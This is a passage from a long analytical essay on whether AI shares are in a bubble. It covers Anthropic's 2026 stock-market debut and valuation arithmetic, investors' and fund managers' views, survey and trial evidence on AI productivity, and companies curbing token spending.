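| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $1.60 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $2.19 trillion |

The values in the table assume about 18.1 billion shares, the number implied by Global Rift's figures. They are consistent with Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), which reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The last price comes from *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) by AiSeek, a little-known news site, but MarketWatch also reported, in *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), that the shares had been "on a tear".

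The sale offers evidence for both sides. In late October, Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that people expected a value of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion and a sale of about $100 billion. The company settled for less, so the investors who bought at the offer price did not accept just any price. But between 20 November and 3 December the shares rose 37%, which added almost $600 billion to the company's value. It is hard to think of news about the next decade's profits that would justify such a large rise in under two weeks.

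A shortage of shares may explain some of the rise. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price for the whole company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for small investors. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index hold more than $800 billion and will need to buy shares when Anthropic joins the index on 21 December. Other investors can buy first in the hope of selling to them. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Supply should grow later, since early owners can usually sell their remaining shares within months.

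### What Anthropic would have to earn

At the first day's close, buyers valued Anthropic at $1.76 trillion. These steps give the revenue it would need in ten years' time for those buyers to earn a 9% annual return.

1. At 9% a year, $1.76 trillion must grow to $4.17 trillion by late 2036 (1.76 × 1.09¹⁰).
2. Assume that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares, so that the whole return comes from the share price. Assume too that it spends its present cash on growth.
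3. Assume that by 2036 it is a mature company, still growing, and that investors pay 25 times its annual profit. It must then earn $167 billion a year after tax. Alphabet, one of the most profitable companies in the world, earned about $132 billion in 2025.
4. If tax takes 20%, Anthropic needs $208 billion before tax.
5. Divide that by the profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs but before tax, to get the revenue.

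Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. The last column shows how fast it would have to grow from there.

| Profit margin in 2036 | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.08 trillion | 41% |
| 20% | $1.04 trillion | 31% |
| 30% | $694 billion | 26% |
| 40% | $521 billion | 23% |

With a 30% margin, Anthropic would need about $694 billion in revenue, roughly what Amazon had in 2025. That figure rises to $911 billion if the buyer wants 12% a year, to $1.16 trillion if investors in 2036 pay only 15 times profit, or to about $850 billion if the company issues 2% more shares each year to pay staff or raise money. Someone who bought at $121.04 on 3 December needs about $865 billion even on the original assumptions.

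Growth of 26% a year looks modest compared with Anthropic's past growth. Its revenue rose from about $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded that of the first half of the year. If revenue reached $200 billion in 2027, growth of about 15% a year would be enough after that. The assumption is not absurd, though few companies of that size have sustained even 15% for nine years.

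The margin is harder to judge. Tully reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of 10%. That figure leaves out the shares Anthropic gives to staff, which are a real cost to its other owners. With those shares and some other items included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, according to Global Rift. But its compute spending has fallen sharply relative to revenue, from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If it stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic could spend 22 cents of each dollar on staff and everything else and still have a 30% margin.

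The first-day price is therefore reasonable if Anthropic can keep charging far more than its models cost to run. If cheaper open-weight models hold its margin at 10%, the price is far too high, because Anthropic would need about three times Amazon's 2025 revenue to justify it. Griffin made the same point to Burger when he said that everything depended on Anthropic becoming essential to its customers.

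### The investors who agree with Griffin

Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager who made his name by profiting from the 1987 crash, holds the view most like Griffin's. In mid-October 2026, 龙 reported that he had compared American shares with those on the eve of the 2000 collapse and said he would bet on falling prices throughout 2027. A year earlier he had told CNBC that the market felt like 1999 and could still surge before its peak. His argument relies on the resemblance to 2000, but it is weakened by the fact that the biggest companies then were about twice as expensive relative to their profits. He has a reason to spread alarm because he will make money if prices fall, but unlike most commentators, he will also lose money if he is wrong.

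According to 龙, an executive at GMO, a Boston investment firm known for warning about earlier booms, said in October that an oversupply of shares and a slowdown in building AI infrastructure would together burst the bubble. Investors who are already fully invested have to sell something else to buy new shares. Anthropic and SpaceX alone raised $156 billion within six months. In the study by Greenwood and colleagues, heavy share issuance was also more common in booms that crashed than in those that didn't.

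The $156 billion is about a quarter of one per cent of the value of the S&P 500, which may be too little to move the market. But the 95% of Anthropic that it has not yet sold to the public is worth more than ten times as much, and its owners will be able to sell at some point. The slowdown had not begun by late October, when Meta raised the lower end of its forecast for capital spending in 2026 by $5 billion. GMO tends to favour cheap shares, so it falls behind when expensive ones rise. Clients have more reason to stay with it if they believe that the expensive ones are in a bubble.

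Michael Burry, who endorsed Griffin's warning about GPU prices, also disputes the profits that large cloud companies report. In November 2025 he argued that these companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years and would understate that cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In the example of the $6 billion purchase, chips that lasted three years would cost their owner $2 billion a year instead of $1 billion, so the reported profit would be $1 billion too high. Nvidia replied that its customers assume a life of four to six years based on experience, and that chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. The dispute is about how long old chips can keep earning high rents. Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in 2025, and he now sells a financial newsletter, which dramatic forecasts can help promote.

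### The investors and companies that disagree

Huang, one of Nvidia's largest shareholders, responded to talk of an AI bubble in November 2025 by telling investors, "From our vantage point, we see something very different." He argued that demand for GPUs did not depend on AI products alone, because companies were also moving ordinary computing onto them. Nvidia sees its customers' orders before anyone else, but an order shows only that a cloud company expects to earn money from the chips. Equipment makers also had full order books in early 2000.

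The heads of the AI companies have been less united. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but that the technology was extremely important. His remark deserves more weight than a denial would, because OpenAI depends on those investors for money and he had a strong incentive to say the opposite.

Banks have made the most careful case against a bubble. Goldman Sachs strategists compared the technology leaders with those of 2000 and argued that share prices had risen because profits had, and that the leading companies could pay for most of their investment from their own cash. In the dot-com boom, many companies had neither profits nor cash. This is a strong argument against the broad version of Griffin's claim, because a 40% rise in a share price can be sensible if profits also rise by 40%.

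Part of that argument has since weakened. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle borrowed $326 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Global Rift. Sceptics also reply, as in the chip example, that much of the profit comes from spending inside the AI industry and will shrink if that spending does. Banks also earn fees from the share sales and loans that a boom brings.

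Some brokers are even more optimistic. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150 a share and told clients to buy, Dina reports. That target would value the company at about $2.7 trillion, and it is no more extreme than the recent price rise. But for an investor who paid $150 to earn 9% a year, Anthropic would need to reach about $1.07 trillion in revenue at a 30% margin, which would make it the largest company in the world by sales, or close to it.

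Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, takes a middle view. After the fall of 20 November, he said investors were giving up the idea that companies could spend unlimited sums on AI and support the stock market, but he did not think this would end the wider rise in share prices that began in October 2022. Shares in most companies outside technology rose that day, which gives his view some support.

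### What fund managers say and do

In Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers, 34% of respondents in November 2026 named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. It ranked first for the first time since the summer, ahead of the risk that the large cloud companies would struggle to repay their debts, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). In the same survey, 52% expected one of those companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, as EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) reports, and 38% thought companies were spending too much on AI.

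A manager who names a bubble as the main risk may still think it quite unlikely, so the 34% who did so don't necessarily agree with Griffin. In the October survey, 161 managers with $453 billion between them answered a more direct question. JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) reports that 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Even this result is ambiguous, because someone who expects a bubble next year may think that prices are fair now and have further to rise.

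It is clearer how the managers invested their clients' money. The survey takes the percentage of managers who hold more technology shares than their benchmark (the index against which clients judge them) and subtracts the percentage who hold fewer.

| Survey, 2026 | Named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | Net percentage with extra technology shares |
|---|---|---|
| June | 28% | 26% |
| October | 23% | 37% |
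| November | 34% | 12% |

The October figure of 37% was the highest since August 2020. Bank of America collected the answers between 2 and 8 October, and both the chip index and the S&P 500 peaked on the 6th. The managers therefore held the most technology, and worried less about a bubble than in June or November, just as prices were peaking. They sold after prices had fallen. Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026) calls the November cut in their technology holdings the largest for 20 years.

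The earlier surveys show how managers could worry about a bubble and still own so many AI shares. 卜's *高处不胜寒？* reports that in June, 56% said AI shares were in a "boom" and 21% said they had reached "euphoria". Four-fifths called chip shares the most crowded trade, but only 9% thought prices already reflected all of AI's benefits for shares. 许's *美银全球基金经理调查* reports that in August an AI bubble was again the most common choice of tail risk, at 32%, while managers held just 3.5% of their funds in cash, one of the lowest figures on record.

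Fund managers' pay helps to explain why they might stay in a market they believe is overpriced. A manager who avoids AI shares while they rise will trail the index and may lose clients within a year or two, whereas one who owns them in a crash will lose money along with everyone else. Staying in the market can therefore be safer for a manager's career.

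## Are companies getting value from the AI they use?

Companies' spending on AI supports AI share prices, and those companies will eventually want a return. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Griffin's description of their results as "very uneven". Most companies report little or no gain so far, while a small minority report a large one. It is harder to tell how far ahead that minority is and whether the rest will catch up.

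### What companies report

The consulting firm McKinsey runs the best-known survey. Its report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), draws on 1,719 responses collected between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit. That share had barely changed in a year, although more organisations had taken AI beyond pilot projects. Among people who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive.

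Some of the gains are visible only inside departments. About four in ten respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less. A saving of that size in one department can easily be too small to notice in the whole company's accounts.

McKinsey sells advice on profiting from AI, so it has some interest in finding that companies struggle to do so. Economists without that interest have found even smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the American firms, 78% used some form of AI, but 91% reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain across all the American firms was about 0.25%, and they expected a further 2.3% over the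 next three years.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives similar questions in late 2025. Their answers implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by 0.6% in 2025 and would add another 1.8% in 2026. The two surveys took place within weeks of each other and share an author, yet this one found a gain for 2025 more than twice as large as the other found over three years. Executives evidently cannot measure AI's effect precisely, though both groups put the gain so far below 1% a year.

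The typical firm also spends very little on AI. In the finance executives' survey, the median large company expected to spend $258 per employee in 2026 and the median small one $357, mostly on subscriptions and training. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, $300 pays for about six hours of their time. AI could easily save that much time, and so be worth buying, without noticeably changing profit. But spending at that level would not support the revenue investors expect from AI companies, so the typical firm will have to find much more valuable uses for AI.

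The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses, most of them small. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Larger firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

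Charts of the Census series can mislead, because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports 10% from one of the last surveys with the old question, so much of the apparent jump to 17% or 18% came from the new wording. The bureau also counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

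### What happens in controlled trials

Executives and employees may be wrong about what AI does for them. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, has run two such trials with experienced programmers.

In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). If experts can misjudge even the direction of the effect, McKinsey's finding that 80% of those surveyed felt more productive is weak evidence of a real gain.

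A second trial, with newer tools, began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

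Neither of the later results rules out zero benefit, but METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours without it. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

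The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. Agents have improved a good deal even since the second trial. Skilled people are also reluctant to work without AI, which suggests that they value it, though the first trial shows that they could be mistaken.

Trials in other occupations found clear gains even with the weaker models of 2020 to 2023. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with it. Beginners improved most, while the best agents hardly improved at all. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better.

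Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a sharper contrast among 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. On a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. Rinehart (2026), reviewing the evidence for a Senate committee, likewise warned that AI can leave quality unchanged or worsen it on tasks beyond a model's abilities.

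These results suggest why two companies with the same AI subscription could get very different value from it. A call centre with many new recruits resembles the setting where AI helped most, while a team of specialists maintaining software they know very well resembles the early 2025 setting where it slowed people down. The effect seems to have varied even within METR's second trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speed-up of 6% across all the programmers, and 25% for the one who gained most.

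### What shows up in the records of firms

Trials usually last hours or weeks and measure performance on individual tasks. Economists test whether the gains carry over to a working business by linking AI use to records of pay, jobs and output.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in occupations suited to chatbots, and matched their answers to official records. According to Yotzov and colleagues, the study found that the effects on earnings and employment were close to zero as of 2024. The workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, much less than in most trials. Employers could still have benefited and kept the gains as profit, but gains from such a small time saving would be hard to see.

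A team led by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, however, estimated from American payroll data that generative AI had cut employment among workers aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it, relative to other workers. If that is right, some employers are already saving on wages by using AI for work they used to give to beginners. The estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, but other changes in the market for young programmers may still explain part of the drop.

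Comparing the output of firms with and without AI is harder, because AI would get credit for advantages that its adopters already had. Yotzov's team found that British firms with higher productivity and pay were more likely to use AI. To try to avoid this problem, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used AI adoption among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it for reasons unrelated to their own performance. They estimated that adoption raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment in the short term, with larger gains at medium-sized and large firms and at those that also invested in training and software.

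That is much more than executives report. But the survey behind the study asked about "big data" analysis together with AI, so part of the 4% may come from older techniques. The chief executives at Griffin's dinner also told him AI success stories that turned out to involve other methods.

Data on American industries are less clear. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper using figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs in its main model, but the link is weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. Another BEA paper, from July 2026, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to TechInformed.

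### What the national figures show

US output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) put the rise over the year to the second quarter at 2.2%. Both rates are well above the average of 1% to 1.5% a year since the early 2000s reported in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

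The timing does not fit AI very well, though. CME Group puts productivity growth at 2.0% for 2023, 3.0% for 2024 and, on the first estimate, 2.2% for 2025. Growth was fastest in 2024, when fewer firms used AI and the models were much weaker. The Federal Reserve paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

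The executives' estimates are consistent with this. The quarter of one per cent over three years in Yotzov's survey is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The 0.6% in Baslandze's survey would be about a quarter of productivity growth in 2025, but it is probably too high for the country as a whole. The firms that gained most used AI to develop products or to reach and serve customers. When a firm uses AI to win a customer from a rival, its revenue per employee rises and the rival's falls, but the economy gains nothing.

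Forecasts vary enormously. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put the gain in total productivity (output compared with all inputs, not only labour) at no more than 0.66% over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably take over by the average cost saving on that work:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which would make it about 16% higher after a decade. Most of the gap between this estimate and Acemoglu's comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early trials, and took the share of work AI can do from estimates made in 2023. If both numbers were three times as large, the gain would be nine times as large, or about 6%. AI can now do far more than it could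 then, so his figure looks too low as an upper limit, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

Goldman's later work is more cautious about the present. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank found no such link across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives described major productivity gains at a Federal Reserve conference in November. Three days later, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson described productivity gains only as possible "in the future", according to *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since technology companies have the staff and the kind of work that suit AI best.

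A July note by Federal Reserve economists (2026) pointed out that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while national data so far show few signs of a transformation.

### How uneven are the results?

These surveys give some idea of how AI's gains are spread across firms. A direct measure would rank firms by how much AI has raised their productivity or profit and compare those near the top with the median firm, but none of the surveys publishes such a ranking.

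In Yotzov's American sample, 91% of firms saw no effect on output per employee, so both the median firm and the firm at the 90th percentile gained nothing. The average gain of 0.25% comes entirely from the remaining 9%. If all of those firms gained, their average was close to 3%. The survey can't show how much the most successful firms gained, because its top category is any gain above 5%. The researchers counted every answer in that category as 7.5%, so a firm that had doubled its output per employee would look the same as one that had raised it by 6%.

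McKinsey's survey classes respondents as "high performers" if they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant. They made up about 6% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026, even though AI models improved rapidly over that year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. High performers were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, and twice as likely to have a set process for measuring its effects.

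Respondents whose organisations had redesigned their work were much more likely to report a large gain, but most of them did not report one. The survey had 92 high performers and 1,429 others, and about 68 of the first group and 357 of the second had redesigned their work. High performers therefore made up only 16% of those who had redesigned, compared with about 2% of those who had not.

The answers also don't prove that redesign caused the gains. A well-run company may both reorganise successfully and earn more from AI. A manager who has just led an expensive reorganisation also has a motive to believe that it worked. And companies that measure the effects of AI are more likely to find some, so measurement may explain part of the difference between the leaders and the rest.

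The European study found the same pattern, with larger gains where firms also paid for training and software. It is better evidence that firms need to invest in more than AI itself, because it used output data instead of managers' opinions of their success.

### Why a worker's gain may not reach the accounts

When AI doubles the speed of coding, the whole project speeds up by much less. According to Dubach, coding takes only 25% to 35% of the time needed to produce software, and the rest goes on planning, testing, reviewing and fixing. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project, doubling its speed shortens the project to 85 hours, so the team can complete 18% more projects a year. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the team could complete only 43% more. The gain is smaller if colleagues have to spend longer checking what the AI wrote.

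To make money from the spare hours, the employer then has to sell more or pay for fewer hours. Firms have mostly avoided job cuts so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about firms in its region. If staffing stays the same and customers do not buy more, the saved time goes into better work, more meetings or an easier day. Employees may therefore be right that AI helps them, even though their employer earns no more.

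Competition can also pass the benefit of AI on to clients. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return in half the time, each will have to cut its fees or lose business to those that do. Profits may end up where they started. This need not reduce the value of AI companies much, because an accounting firm that cancelled its AI subscription would return to its old costs while still charging the lower fees. Firms can therefore keep paying for AI that has not raised their profits, and the 63% in McKinsey's survey who did not report any effect on profit are not all about to cancel.

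Companies have good reason to look for the cheapest model that can do the job, and some already limit their AI use because of the cost.

### Late or absent?

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, decades after large companies began buying computers. Many economists expect AI to follow a similar course because it is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions possible. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has these features, but that such technologies have always taken a long time to integrate into the economy.

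Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new general technology, a company has to retrain its staff, reorganise its work and develop new products. These are investments, but accountants and statisticians mostly record the spending as a cost and don't count the asset it creates.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each bring in $200,000 a year, for total sales of $20 million. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the company's work around AI. Sales fall to $18 million, and measured productivity drops by 10% to $180,000 per employee. In the third year, all 100 serve customers with methods that are 15% better, and productivity rises to $230,000. On a chart, measured productivity falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. The company was never actually less productive, because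 for two years it was producing new methods as well as its usual services. The statistics also exaggerate the later improvement, because they count the extra sales but not the investment that made them possible.

The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software would have put American productivity about 16% above the official level by the end of 2017. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites a 2025 study by McElheran and colleagues for a similar pattern with AI, in which adopters first lose productivity and later gain it.

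Baslandze and colleagues see signs in their survey that sales lag behind productivity gains. Asked directly about output per worker, executives at large companies put the 2025 gain from AI at 2.1% and those at small companies at 1.7%, about three times the 0.6% implied by their answers on revenue and staffing. The productivity gains they reported for 2025 were also close to the revenue gains they expected in 2026, which would fit a lag of about a year. But executives would also give these answers if they overestimated how much AI was helping, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did.

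One weakness of the J-curve as a defence of AI spending is that a believer can explain any disappointing result as the bottom of the J. It also doesn't fit the typical company very well. A firm that spends $300 per employee, mostly on subscriptions, is not going through a costly reorganisation that hides its gains. Only about a quarter of McKinsey's ordinary respondents said they had redesigned their work, and ITPro reports that the consulting firm Accenture found changes to company processes lagging behind the use of AI. Most firms have not yet made the investment that the theory says must come before the gains, so their delay has hardly begun, and they may never reorganise.

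Several kinds of evidence could separate a delay from an absence of gains:

- **Firms that reorganised early.** If gains are merely late, firms that redesigned their work in 2024 or 2025 should pull ahead of similar firms in sales per employee by 2027 or 2028. If they still have no lead by then, the theory has failed where it had the best chance of success.
- **Executives' own forecasts.** Finance executives expected AI to raise revenue per employee by 1.8% in 2026. If next year's survey again finds about 0.6%, the supposed one-year lag will look like wishful thinking. Yotzov's team plans to repeat its surveys twice a year, which will allow the same check on the 2.3% that American firms expect over three years.
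- **The order of events.** A delay should leave traces in company records. Spending on training and redesign should rise first and level off as output grows. Where output grows without that earlier spending, something else is probably responsible.
- **Differences between industries.** Productivity should accelerate most in the industries that use AI most, compared with their own growth before 2022.

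Any effect of AI will become clear last in national productivity figures, because recessions and data revisions can hide an effect of half a percentage point for years. Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts that recent inventions match those of the past. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Recent growth has helped his chances, but winning would not by itself show that AI was the reason.

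A delay in AI profits makes shares worth less today, even if the profits eventually arrive in full. At a required return of 9% a year, profits that arrive five years later than expected are worth 35% less today. Someone who priced AI shares on the earlier date would have paid about one and a half times what they were worth, or more than twice if the delay were ten years. Griffin warned in 2025 that AI might need 20 or 30 years to deliver what its promoters promised in three to five. If he is right about the timing and investors have believed the promoters, the delay alone is enough to produce a bubble.

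## How large are the AI bills, and are customers cutting them?

While investors wait for AI to raise profits, customers have to keep paying for it. During 2026 many companies were alarmed by their AI bills, so they limited their staff's use of AI and moved easy work to cheaper models. Businesses' spending on AI still reached a record in October, but it had barely grown since July because prices were falling nearly as fast as use was rising.

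### How businesses pay

With seat pricing, a company pays a fixed monthly fee for each employee who has access, as with office software. The fee usually covers use up to a limit, which is higher on more expensive plans. With token pricing, the company pays separately for the text the model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Output costs more because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. In late 2023, according to *Prices Tumble*, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, then its leading model. At those prices, summarising a 3,000-word report in 300 words cost about five cents.

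The cost of a heavy user falls on the AI company under seat pricing and on the employer under token pricing. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), summarising a June Financial Times report, attributes rising bills to the move from flat subscriptions to token pricing and to the spread of agents.

Agents use so many tokens because a model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent has to resend the record of the job at every step. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent takes 100 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 500 written by the model and 500 from things like test results. By the end, the model has read 6.95 million tokens and written 50,000. A short question and answer might use 1,000 tokens, so this one job uses as many tokens as 7,000 of those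 exchanges.

An agent on a longer job of 200 steps reads 23.9 million tokens, more than three times as many, because at each step it rereads its record of all the earlier ones. Agents can slow this growth by summarising that record. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* says that bills increasingly grow "with autonomy, not headcount".

AI companies also charge much less for text that a model has just read, often about a tenth of the normal price. Most of an agent's input is repeated text, so list prices greatly overstate what customers pay. A better guide is the average price paid per token, which the data firm Ornn tracks. 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026), on Wallstreetcn, reports that Ornn's figure for Anthropic fell from more than $1.70 per million tokens in mid-September to $0.83 later in the autumn, when OpenAI's was $0.45.

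If the programmer gives the agent ten 100-step jobs a day for 21 working days, the month's work takes 1.47 billion tokens.

| Average price per million tokens | Monthly bill for one programmer |
|---|---|
| $1.70 (Anthropic, mid-September 2026) | $2,499 |
| $0.83 (Anthropic, later in the autumn) | $1,220 |
| $0.45 (OpenAI, later in the autumn) | $662 |

If the programmer costs the employer $15,000 a month, the $1,220 bill is covered once the agent saves about 8% of the programmer's time. Griffin's estimate of a 15% to 25% gain in software engineering would easily cover it, but the employer would owe the same amount if the programmer gained nothing.

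### From leaderboards to limits

Early in 2026, many technology companies treated a large token bill as a sign of a good employee, a trend called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon ranked staff on a leaderboard by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

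But tokens measure what AI costs, and an employee can climb a leaderboard by giving agents pointless work. Vincent Gusdorf of the credit rating agency Moody's made a similar point in ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), an Associated Press report from July: "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI."

AI bills soon exceeded budgets. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company whose 20,000 developers each use $200 of tokens a month, or $4 million in total. If that doubled every two months for a year, it would reach $256 million a month, so companies had to step in quickly. Landymore also mentions one employee who spent more than $150,000 in a month, and an Nvidia executive whose research team spent more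 on AI than on salaries.

Uber used up its AI budget in four months. A senior executive said the company could not see productivity gains clear enough to justify the cost. Soon afterwards, in June, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 worth of tokens a month. That is still generous, since 10,000 employees who reached the limit would spend $180 million a year. Price cuts since then also let employees do more work within the limit. The programmer in the example would have exceeded it at Anthropic's mid-September price, but the same work would have cost less than the limit later in the autumn.

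Other large companies made similar changes at about the same time. According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, Meta was reportedly reining in staff spending on Anthropic's models and other AI tools, and AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The AT&T story comes from the news site The Information. Walmart also introduced limits. *Tokenomics* (Flight, 2026), a note for clients of Citadel Securities, reports that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, so it had a reason beyond cost to drop a rival product.

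Some of the loudest complaints came from executives with something else to sell. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value. Microsoft's Satya Nadella promoted his own company's approach while warning that AI customers give up private data as well as money. The spending limits are better evidence, because a company has little reason to restrict a tool that clearly pays for itself.

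### The $500 million month

Landymore also repeats a claim that one company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. He qualifies it with "reportedly", does not name the company, and links to an earlier article on the same site, Futurism. That article's headline calls the spending accidental and does not name the company either.

Judging by Anthropic's accounts, the story is surprising but not impossible. Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, so the customer in the story would have accounted for about an eighth of a typical month's revenue. Two unnamed customers brought in almost a quarter of its 2025 revenue, 许 reports, citing the S-1 Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. They paid an average of less than $50 million a month each, under a tenth of the amount in the story, although the largest bills have probably grown since.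 Until someone names the company or produces the bill, the story is a rumour and should not be used to judge how much customers waste.

### What the heaviest users spend

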